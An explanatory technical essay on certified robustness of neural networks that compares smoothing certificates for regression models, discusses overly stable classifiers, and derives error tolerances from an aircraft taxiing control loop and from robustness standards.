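Averaging several outputs should help keep a regressor within tolerance, but this is difficult to prove. In the worst case, all the acceptable outputs lie at the edge of the accepted range, and a single bad one pulls the average outside. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues therefore widen the range for the average when it is taken over a finite number of outputs. This widening, which they call a discount, allows for some bad outputs, provided the model's outputs have known limits.

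*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this widening by sorting n noisy outputs, discarding a fraction α from each end and averaging the rest. When α = 0, this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one half, it becomes the median.

If no more than αn outputs are unacceptable, trimming removes all of them, even if they are all at the same end. The remaining outputs lie in the accepted range, so their average does too. If a single output is acceptable under attack with probability q, the average is acceptable with probability at least P(Binomial(n, 1 − q) ≤ αn).

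Suppose 90 percent of single outputs are acceptable and the model uses 50 copies. Trimming 15 percent of the outputs from each end makes the result acceptable with 94 percent probability, and trimming 20 percent raises this to 99 percent. Trimming too little can make the guarantee worse than for a single run. Here, the fraction trimmed from each end, α, has to be at least 0.136 to improve it.

The percentile bound for the median works for any regressor, although Rekavandi and colleagues describe their own result as the first probabilistic certificate for all regression models with continuous outputs. The percentile bound can also be stronger. In the steering example, it certifies a radius of 0.5, while trimming with α near one half certifies at most about 0.24, even with very many copies. Trimming counts outputs that are too high and too low together, and its proof allows for all of them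 to be on the same side.

### Tests on camera positioning

Both papers used photographs of outdoor scenes from the Cambridge Landmarks dataset to test DSAC*, a system that works out a camera's position from a single photograph.

Miri Rekavandi and colleagues used 120 test images of one scene, Great Court, and averaged ten noisy outputs. Averaging reduced the position error but gave smaller certified radii than a single noisy run. They accepted errors of up to 5 metres with P = 80 percent, but their 200 percent discount widened the range for the average to 15 metres.

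Rekavandi and colleagues got almost the same results on Great Court without the discount. They also tested King's College with a tolerance of 1 metre and St. Mary Church with a tolerance of 5 metres. In all three scenes, trimming gave a lower certified median error than a single noisy run at every radius tested. This measure adds a penalty of 1.5 metres to an image's error if the attack is larger than the image's certified radius. Some images had no certificate, including some with poor lighting or an obstructed view.

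These results fall far short of showing that a vehicle could rely on the system. An error of 5 metres can put a car in the wrong lane. Both papers estimated p from only 100 or 200 noisy copies at 75 percent confidence, so up to a quarter of the estimates could be too high. By comparison, Jia and colleagues allowed a 0.1 percent chance of error for each image.

The perturbations were also tiny, with a largest l2 radius of 0.1 in the RS-Reg test. An image of 480 by 854 pixels has about 1.2 million colour values, so an attack of this size spread equally across them would change each by only 0.00009. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is about a fortieth of the step between two adjacent levels on the usual 256-level colour scale.

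### Using the variance and the gradient

Zhang and Frank use the variance V of the noisy outputs to bound how far the average can move. This gives a better certificate than using the average's range alone.

To compare the averages at x and x′, one can reuse the noisy copies of x and give each a weight w. The weight is the number of times likelier that image is as a copy of x′ than as a copy of x. The drift is then the average of (f − g(x)) · (w − 1) over the copies of x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of f times the standard deviation of w. For Gaussian noise, the variance of w is exp(R²/σ²) − 1, so

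|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ √V · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1).

Setting the right-hand side equal to t and solving for R gives the certified radius:

r = σ · √(log(1 + t²/V)).

In the steering example V is 25, so r = 0.5 · √(log 2) ≈ 0.416, more than three times the radius computed from the output range. Zhang and Frank find a function that reaches this bound, so knowing the variance alone is not enough to prove a larger radius.

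A function that reaches the bound has to have a particular slope at x. If the actual slope is different, the radius can be larger. Let G be the norm of the gradient of g at x, meaning the rate at which the smoothed output changes in its steepest direction. The largest possible drift is then

D(R) = √(V − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R · G.

The last term is the drift along a straight line with slope G. The other term accounts for the drift that could occur if the rest of the variance comes from bends in the function. The certified radius is the largest R for which D(R) is at most t.

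With G = 2, the slope accounts for only 1 of the 25 units of variance, and the radius rises to about 0.493. With a slope of zero, it is about 0.535. A steeper slope does not always make the radius smaller. The radius is 0.416 at G = 8.3, the same as without the gradient, but 0.5 at G = 10. At G = 10, the slope accounts for all the variance, so the function must be a straight line.

For bounded outputs, Zhang and Frank combine the mean, variance, gradient and range. This version has no simple formula, but they prove that the worst attack shifts the input along the gradient and that the worst function varies only in that direction. A problem with hundreds of pixels therefore reduces to a one-dimensional problem that a program can solve numerically. The certificate needs only the length of the gradient, which takes far fewer samples to estimate than its direction.

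### Results on digits and faces

Zhang and Frank tested the network that estimates the angle of a handwritten digit on 100 images, with a drift tolerance of 10 degrees and the best noise level for each method. The table gives the mean certified radius and the share of images that were both certified at a given radius and correct to within 10 degrees.

| Method | Mean radius | Radius 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
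|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and range | 0.090 | 81% | 57% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| The same, with the gradient | 0.210 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 54% | 5% |
| α-smoothing (trimming) | 0.120 | 80% | 65% | 39% | 7% | 0% |

The gradient makes a large difference, mainly because it allows stronger noise. The best noise level was 0.75 with the gradient and 0.06 for the other two methods. At noise levels of 0.5 and above, α-smoothing certified nothing because too few individual outputs fell within 10 degrees, even though their average was stable. The percentile bound for the median does not need most outputs to be close together, so it would not fail in this way and would have been a stronger baseline.

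The comparison set a probability of 0.9 for every method. For α-smoothing, this is the chance that the output is acceptable under attack, but for Zhang and Frank's method, it is the confidence that the estimates of V and G are right.

They also certified MiVOLO-v2, an existing network that estimates a person's age from a photograph, without retraining it. With a tolerance of six years, the mean radius was 2.15 with the gradient, 1.65 without it and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which failed to certify 59 of the 100 images. All three methods used noise of 0.75 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, and this noise hides much of a face. Choosing the noise level by the mean radius also favours models whose output hardly changes with the image.

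The certificates depend on estimates of V and G that are accurate only for large samples. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that they have no strict guarantee for a finite number of copies. They report that the approximation is very accurate from about 10,000 copies, but the age test used 5,000.

Rare extreme outputs are the main danger. Suppose one noisy copy in 100,000 causes an unbounded model to output 10,000 degrees. This adds about 1,000 to the variance, but a sample of 5,000 copies has a 95 percent chance of including no such copy. The program would then certify a radius of 0.416, although the formula supports only about 0.08 with the true variance. Limiting the steering output to 25 degrees either way prevents this.

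Zhang and Frank checked their certificates by attacking the digit network. On average, an attack needed a perturbation 3.4 times the certified radius to move the output out of tolerance. For two of the 100 images, however, an attack succeeded inside the certified radius, in one case at 39 percent of it. They attribute this to sampling error and point out that 2 percent is below the 5 percent their confidence level allows. But the number of wrong estimates could be higher than two, because most certificates have so much slack that an attack may fail even when the radius is badly overestimated.

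### Checking the objection about the reference value

Zhang and Frank criticise RS-Reg and α-smoothing for centring their certificates on f(x), and the two earlier papers mostly support this criticism. Both define robustness by the distance from a value y. In RS-Reg, the notation defines y as the base model's output, but the advice on training also treats it as the true value. In the α-smoothing paper, the user sets the accepted range "around f(x)". Neither paper uses the smoothed output as the reference.

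Zhang and Frank add that moving the range to g(x) would invalidate the earlier guarantees. For α-smoothing, this is true only if the program uses the same noisy copies to choose the centre and to count the acceptable outputs. The proof works for any interval fixed before counting starts. An operator could compute the prediction from one batch of copies, centre the range on it, and count acceptable outputs in a second batch. This requires more network runs but not a wider tolerance. RS-Reg is harder to adapt because f(x) appears in its formulas for the average.

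Zhang and Frank's certificate has a smaller gap, because it covers the exact average over all possible noise, while a deployed system averages a finite number of copies. In the steering example, the standard error of the average is 0.5 degrees with 100 copies and 0.07 with 5,000, so the operator should leave some margin below t.

### Smoothing a model that predicts traffic

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests smoothing on models that predict where another vehicle will go. The attacks mislead these models by slightly changing the vehicle's past path, while keeping it one that a real car could drive. The paper does not compute certificates, so its results show only how smoothing performs against the attacks tested.

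They averaged 20 predictions made from noisy inputs. They added the noise either to the vehicle's past positions or to its control inputs, such as acceleration, and in the second case recalculated the path from the noisy controls. The table gives the average prediction error in metres for Trajectron++, one of two models they tested, on recordings from German roundabouts.

| Defence | No attack | Attack of up to 0.25 m | Attack of up to 1 m |
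|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| Position noise of 0.25 m | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| Control noise of 0.25 m, also used in training | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
| Control noise of 1 m | 0.793 | 10.604 | 10.088 |

Moderate noise greatly reduced the damage, especially when the model had also trained on noisy paths. Too much noise made the model perform worse than it did with no defence. The benefit also depended on the data. On simulated left turns, position noise of 0.25 metres reduced the error of Trajectron++ under the weakest attack only from 0.663 to 0.637 metres.

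Smoothing roughly tripled Trajectron++'s error on the roundabouts when there was no attack. This is an exception, noted in the paper's discussion, to the abstract's claim that smoothing improves robustness without compromising accuracy when there is no attack. The claim fits the other model, ADAPT, better. With control noise of 0.25 metres, ADAPT's error without an attack fell from 0.537 to 0.494 metres on the roundabouts and was almost unchanged on the left turns.

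### Assumptions and loss of accuracy

The table compares the smoothing certificates for the steering example, assuming exact knowledge of the noisy outputs.

| Deployed output | Information used | Certified radius | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | mean and output range | 0.127 | known limits on the output |
| Trimmed average | share of outputs within tolerance | up to 0.24 | the user accepts a small chance of a bad output |
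| Average | variance | 0.416 | a reliable estimate of the variance |
| Average | variance and a gradient norm of 2 | 0.493 | reliable estimates of both |
| Median | percentiles | 0.500 | enough copies to locate the percentiles |

The median does well here because the outputs follow a bell curve. If they fell into two separate groups, the median could have almost no certified radius, while the variance would still give one for the average. The choice between the two should therefore depend on how the noisy outputs are distributed on real test images.

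A verifier that bounds the output range needs the network's weights but does not change its predictions. Developers lose accuracy before verification if they have to train a network that is easy to verify. The competition's difficult test cases included two CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design. The one trained for l-infinity perturbations of 2/255 labelled 83.5 percent of unaltered images correctly, while the one trained for 8/255 labelled 57.2 percent correctly.

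Smoothing changes the predictions directly, and more noise usually makes them less accurate. In Zhang and Frank's digit test, the mean error among images certified at a radius of 0.05 was 3.5 degrees with noise of 0.06 and 4.4 degrees with noise of 0.75.

Whether this loss is acceptable depends partly on how common attacks are. For Trajectron++ on the roundabouts, position noise of 0.25 metres increases error by about 0.23 metres in ordinary traffic and reduces it by about 3.6 metres under the weakest attack. Judged by average error alone, smoothing would be worthwhile once about 6 percent of encounters involved such an attack.

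## From a stable model to a safe system

A certificate for k-safety or t-safety describes a model's outputs. Safety is a property of the whole system, such as whether a car stays in its lane. To get from the certificate to the safety of the system, one has to assume five things:

1. The output on the unaltered input is right, or close enough.
2. The parameter range covers the changes that will occur, and nothing in it alters the right answer.
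3. The inputs that someone checked represent the inputs the system will meet.
4. Every deviation that the criterion permits is harmless to whatever acts on the output.
5. The certificate applies to the system as deployed.

If all five assumptions hold, every output in use is within a harmless distance of a correct one. The proof does not establish any of these assumptions, and their failures can add up. If each failed in 2 percent of situations, up to 10 percent could be unprotected.

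### Why developers use the criteria anyway

Pei and colleagues chose criteria based on inputs and outputs because nobody can write a complete specification of good driving. The developers of an ordinary program can in principle state what each operation should do, but such a specification for a driving network would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. It is much easier to require that the steering angle hardly change when the lighting changes. They suggest similar requirements for speech recognition under background noise, for translation when a synonym replaces a word, and for malware detection when someone disguises the code.

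Malware detection suits the approach especially well because a correct disguising tool rewrites a program without altering its malicious function, which guarantees that the right label stays the same. For photographs, someone has to judge whether a change affects the right label.

The criteria also need no labels, so a program can check them on any recorded input. A failed check usually produces a specific altered input that an engineer can inspect, rerun and add to the training data. The engineer can judge whether that input is realistic and whether the deviation matters, so a counterexample is useful even when the five assumptions are in doubt. A proof of stability, however, supports a claim of safety only if those assumptions hold.

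### When a stable answer is wrong

A wrong answer can have as strong a certificate as a right one. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a smoothed classifier that returns the same label for every input and has a certificate for all of them, including those it gets wrong.

A model that classifies an image correctly can also become wrong by keeping the same answer when a perturbation changes the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) studies such perturbations. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly stable models still label it 3.

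To make such images automatically, they took a test digit and found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then changed the test digit to look more like that one, up to a set limit, and asked 40 people to label the results. With an l-infinity limit of 0.4, at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a new label for 37 percent of the automatic examples, compared with 88 percent of the examples that one of the researchers had edited by hand.

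Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at the same limit on these images. The network kept the original label on 96 percent of the 100 automatic examples, but its labels matched the human labels on only 63 percent. On the 50 hand-edited examples, they matched on 12 percent. The proof of certified accuracy was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even on images whose correct label had changed.

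A limit of 0.4 is very large for pixel values between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a network could be stable on all digits only if it gave them all the same label. Certificates for photographs usually cover far smaller changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph, which took a change with an l2 norm of 19. The radius in the results of Jia and colleagues is 0.5. Hiding a very small object takes a much smaller change than replacing the goldfinch did.

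Choosing a better radius does not fully solve the problem. Random noise with the same l2 norm as the pineapple edit is imperceptible, so any l2 ball that includes all such noise also includes the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. If a distance measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any new image perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest example, using only one labelled example per class. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as the classification task itself.

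Training for stability can also make a network less responsive to real changes. When images were altered by at most 0.3 and people changed their labels as a result, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33 percent of the time, while a network trained to resist attacks of up to 0.3 never agreed. Networks trained for limits below 0.1 also agreed less often than the ordinary one, even though the changes to these images were far larger than those limits. This evidence comes from one set of digits, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved stability under large changes.

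Such networks can still score well on ordinary tests because the test set contains few ambiguous digits. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and survives changes of up to 0.4, but it does not define an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large perturbation limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

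Neither k-safety nor t-safety detects excessive stability, because both penalise only changes in the output. Raising k allows the first label to change but never requires it to. If roadworks add temporary lane markings faint enough to fall within the permitted pixel changes, t-safety requires a steering network to keep nearly the same angle.

### Finding the right range of changes

A range can also be too small, or cover the wrong kind of change. Cullen and colleagues show how little a certificate in one norm may guarantee in another. For an image with d values, an l2 certificate of radius r covers every l-infinity change only up to r/√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 covers l-infinity changes of up to 0.0013. That is a third of one step on the usual 256-level colour scale, so the certificate does not cover an attack that changes every value by one step.

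Someone has to find out which natural changes the system will encounter. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), requires developers to use clearly defined attributes to describe the network's domain, the set of inputs it may receive. An example for face images uses a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels, the share of the face that is visible, and the camera angle.

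A draft companion standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), describes two ways to find the relevant changes. Developers can break the intended use down into factors such as weather, lighting and road conditions. They can also collect failures from the field and look for kinds of change that nobody had listed. They need both methods, because people may not think of every factor in advance and field failures show only what has already gone wrong. The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations, such as rain at night.

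### From checked inputs to new ones

Most certificates cover one input at a time. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, separates three questions about unintended behaviour:

- stability: how the system responds to small disturbances around the training points;
- generalization: how it responds to inputs between those points;
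- robustness: how it responds near the boundary of the conditions it was designed for.

A local certificate answers only the question about stability, and only around the points someone checked.

Global proofs are feasible when a network has a few inputs with a clear physical meaning. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which found that the network always turned the aircraft away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. The analysis also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A stability test might have missed this error, because a network can fail to turn the aircraft and still give a stable output when its inputs change slightly.

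The set of all realistic images is hard to define, so a global proof for images has no clear scope. Random sampling can provide a weaker, statistical guarantee. If n inputs drawn independently from actual use all pass, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3/n of all such inputs would fail. For 1,000 camera frames, this limit is 0.3 percent, so a camera that records 30 frames a second could still produce a failing frame about every 11 seconds.

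Few published results come close to 1,000 passes in a row. The calculation also requires that conditions stay the same, so frames recorded in summer are weak evidence about driving on snow. An attacker can also search for the few inputs that fail.

### From a permitted position error to a tolerance

The tolerance t should come from how the system uses the output. Vision-based aircraft taxiing is a good example because researchers have published both a safety requirement and the equations of motion.

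TaxiNet is a neural network that looks at images from a camera on the right wing of a small aircraft. It estimates the distance p from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline, in degrees. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the motion of the aircraft over a time step Δt as

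p ← p + v · Δt · sin θ,

θ ← θ + (v/L) · Δt · tan φ,

where v is the speed of 5 metres per second, L is the distance between the front and rear wheels, and φ is the steering angle. A simple rule computes the steering angle from the network's estimates p̂ and θ̂:

φ = −0.74 · p̂ − 0.44 · θ̂.

Suppose the estimates are wrong by constant amounts, so that p̂ = p + e_p and θ̂ = θ + e_θ. The aircraft settles where it neither turns nor moves sideways, which means that θ and φ are both zero. Putting these values into the steering rule gives

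p = −(e_p + 0.59 · e_θ).

An error of 1 metre in the position estimate therefore moves the aircraft 1 metre off the centreline, and an error of 1 degree in the heading estimate moves it 0.59 metres. To meet Boeing's requirement in the worst case, the errors must satisfy

|e_p| + 0.59 · |e_θ| ≤ 1.5.

These are total errors, so the network's error on unaltered images uses part of the allowance. The table divides the 1.5 metres, assuming this error is at most 0.5 metres and 0.5 degrees.

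| Source of error | Size | Effect on position |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error in position | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Clean error in heading | 0.5° | 0.3 m |
| Permitted drift in heading | 0.5° | 0.3 m |
| Permitted drift in position | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |

The t-safety tolerances are then 0.4 metres for position and 0.5 degrees for heading. A developer who wants a larger tolerance for one output has to reduce another entry in the table. If the clean position error were 1 metre, no drift in position would be acceptable unless the heading became more accurate.

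For a network that outputs the steering angle directly, the total steering error can be at most 0.74 × 1.5, or about 1.1 degrees. A constant error of 2.5 degrees, which is one reading of the tolerance in the driving tests of Pei and colleagues, would leave the aircraft 3.4 metres from the centreline. Their models drove cars, which respond differently, but the comparison shows why a tolerance needs to be justified for the specific vehicle.

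Errors that vary over time could in principle do more damage by pushing the aircraft in time with its own swings. Assuming small angles and a wheelbase of 5 metres, the steering rule damps those swings so strongly that the worst pattern of errors adds less than 1 percent. The calculation also assumes that the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing along it.

### Tolerances that depend on the situation

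A single tolerance has to be strict enough for the most dangerous position. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) computes the starting positions and headings from which TaxiNet fails at its taxiing task. The network's errors caused failures that perfect position estimates would have avoided, mainly near the left and right edges of the runway, though the same errors may be harmless in the middle.

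*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) derives a separate limit on the network's estimates for each region of possible states. For a car that has to keep its lane, the algorithm takes the equations of motion, the steering rule and the set of positions and angles that the car must not leave. It then solves an optimisation problem for a safe radius, which limits how far the network's estimate may be from a reference value. This reference value is a linear function of the true position and angle, fitted to the network's own estimates, so a predictable bias in the network need not count towards the limit.

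This approach is an example of a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes such a contract as a set of permitted estimates for each true state. The network's estimates must lie in this set, and the system must remain safe whenever they do. A t-safety certificate can help establish the first condition once the clean error is known, but establishing the second requires the equations of motion.

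Real networks rarely satisfy a contract perfectly, and a proof that relies on the contract does not cover the cases in which the network breaks it. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of automated landing, uses random samples to estimate the share of cases in which the network complies. Estimating that share to within one percentage point with 99.9 percent confidence takes about 38,000 samples.

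One can also test the complete loop directly. *SAVER* (2024) simulated the taxiing aircraft with random noise on every pixel, starting 5 metres off the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees. The aircraft failed the test, which required at least a 90 percent chance of coming within 1 metre of the centreline in 100 metres. With perfect estimates and a wheelbase of 5 metres, the same steering rule would bring the aircraft to within about 10 centimetres, so the noisy images caused the failure. The test used 381 samples, which give probability estimates accurate only to within 10 percentage points.

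For classifiers, the permitted labels can depend on the situation in the same way. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides TaxiNet's outputs into a few classes of position and heading, then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever reaches an error state. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and derives what the network must get right for the aircraft to stay on the taxiway. In its model, a turn is an error if the aircraft has already turned as far as allowed in that direction, but the same turn can correct the heading if the aircraft points the other way. A fixed k cannot capture this difference, because a label's rank does not depend on whether the resulting turn is safe.

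Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, point out that most verifiers handle only simple relations between a network's inputs and outputs. For automated landing, they add a mathematical model of the camera to the network, which turns the safety question about the whole control loop into a series of robustness queries that existing verifiers can answer.

Such proofs depend on the model that links the aircraft's position to the image. The 2021 work on generative models uses a network to produce the images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also allows for differences between images taken at the same distance and heading, for instance at different points along the runway.

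### Certificates and security

A deployed system may receive an input that someone has already attacked. Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because attacked inputs can have certificates too. A certificate guarantees only that no input within a certain distance gets a different label. If an attacker has moved a photograph well into the region of a wrong label, the method certifies the wrong label.

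Cullen and colleagues conclude that a user cannot tell from a certificate whether an input has been attacked. This is correct, but the certificate still gives some information about the attack. If the certified radius around the received input is 0.5, either the model's answer is the one it would have given without the attack, or the attack was at least 0.5 in size. They accept that the answer is protected if the attacker is known to stay within the certified radius, but in practice nothing forces an attacker to do so.

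They also argue that certificates may make a system less secure. An attacker who can see the certified radius knows that smaller changes will not work and can start searching beyond it. They propose showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A company that believes in a "guarantee" may also neglect other defences, a risk they call security theatre. They support this second concern with a comparison to privacy technology, where similar promises can become advertising, rather than with observations of companies that use certified models.

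Cullen and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that partial protection is still better than none. They reply that the word "guarantee" can draw attention away from other protections. The second is that the methods are still research tools for specialists, who can leave communication with the public until later. They reply that people without technical training already depend on such systems and may overestimate what a certificate means.

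The objection about partial protection is stronger than Cullen and colleagues acknowledge in their reply. Ruling out every attack up to a certain size is useful, and a developer can reduce the risk of overconfidence by publishing the norm, the radius and the expected attacks with the certificate. But they are right that a radius alone is not enough, because an l2 ball of radius 2 might contain many ordinary inputs from one dataset and none from another.

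### Changes between proof and deployment

A certificate for a smoothed model does not apply if the product runs the base model once to save time. A certificate that covers changes to an image after resizing also does not apply if an attacker can alter the full-size original enough that the resized image changes by more than the certificate permits.

Rounding creates a less visible difference between the certified model and the deployed one. Before 2026, the verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this effectively changed the property being checked, so one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers used a fixed software environment, which they acknowledge makes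 borderline results repeatable but does not show how another implementation would behave.

Developers often reduce a network's numerical precision to fit it onto a vehicle's hardware. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 recommends testing whether the network still meets its earlier thresholds after this change. The test has to account for how the new arithmetic affects each operation and for any change in the order of operations. Once the system is in use, the draft requires operators to regularly collect representative data and check it against the same thresholds, more often for high-risk systems.

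### What the standards require

The definition of stability in ISO/IEC 24029-2 is close to the criteria of Pei and colleagues. A stability criterion tests whether a classifier's decision holds for every input in a domain, or whether a regressor's output remains stable there. A developer can check whether the variation stays below a fixed threshold, as in t-safety, or measure how large the stable domain is, which is closer to a certified radius. The stability clauses do not mention top-k sets.

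The standard requires the developer to state at least the input domain, the output space and the expected stability property, but its clauses on stability give no numerical values for these. Under these clauses, a stability criterion also relies on information about the expected output, which may come from the developer or from a simulation. A network's stable output does not provide that information.

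The standard also covers sensitivity, the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. This matters for overly stable models. A note to the definition says that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative, but it almost certainly should read "more likely".

The draft of 24029-3 gives more detail on thresholds but also leaves the numbers to the developer. Before directly testing how a network responds to a perturbation, the developer must choose the highest acceptable failure rate. The developer must consider the task, the conditions of use and accepted good practice, and justify the choice in writing.

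However, under the draft, a developer who sets no threshold at the start of the project must set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". This is a weakness because a poor baseline could lead to a lenient threshold, just as the tolerances in *DeepTest* grew with the model's error. A threshold derived from the control loop would not depend on how well the first version of the network performed.

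EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance on machine learning in a series of concept papers. These set objectives for the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model, as part of a process called learning assurance. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, more research is needed to find efficient and practical ways to show that a system meets the papers' objectives.

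*IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint report by EASA and Collins Aerospace from April 2023, describes applying formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates. The report found that formal methods can provide evidence of stability and robustness for several certification objectives, but that the tools need further development to handle larger networks. It does not recommend particular methods or tools.

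*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Collins team checked this kind of network. The team began with requirements that should hold for all inputs and replaced them with local properties around test points. They used a verifier to try to prove each property and simulations to search for violations. They left the question of how much the local checks could miss to future work, so their results depend on how well the test points represent actual use.

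The best verifiers settled every query about networks of this kind in the 2026 competition. These networks have only 400 to 800 inputs and 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, and large vision networks are harder to verify. Cofer concluded in 2023 that networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could meet the objectives even for critical functions, but that complex networks could not yet.

Maintenance staff could derive the tolerance for a bearing from their inspection schedule. Suppose they leave a bearing in place if its predicted remaining life is at least 150 hours, and the next inspection is 100 hours away. The prediction must then be no more than 50 hours too high. If the network overestimates by up to 30 hours on unaltered data, disturbances in the sensor readings must not raise the prediction by more than another 20 hours. Disturbances that lower the prediction only cause staff to replace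 some bearings too early. A verifier can check the 20-hour limit, but someone who knows the schedule has to supply it.
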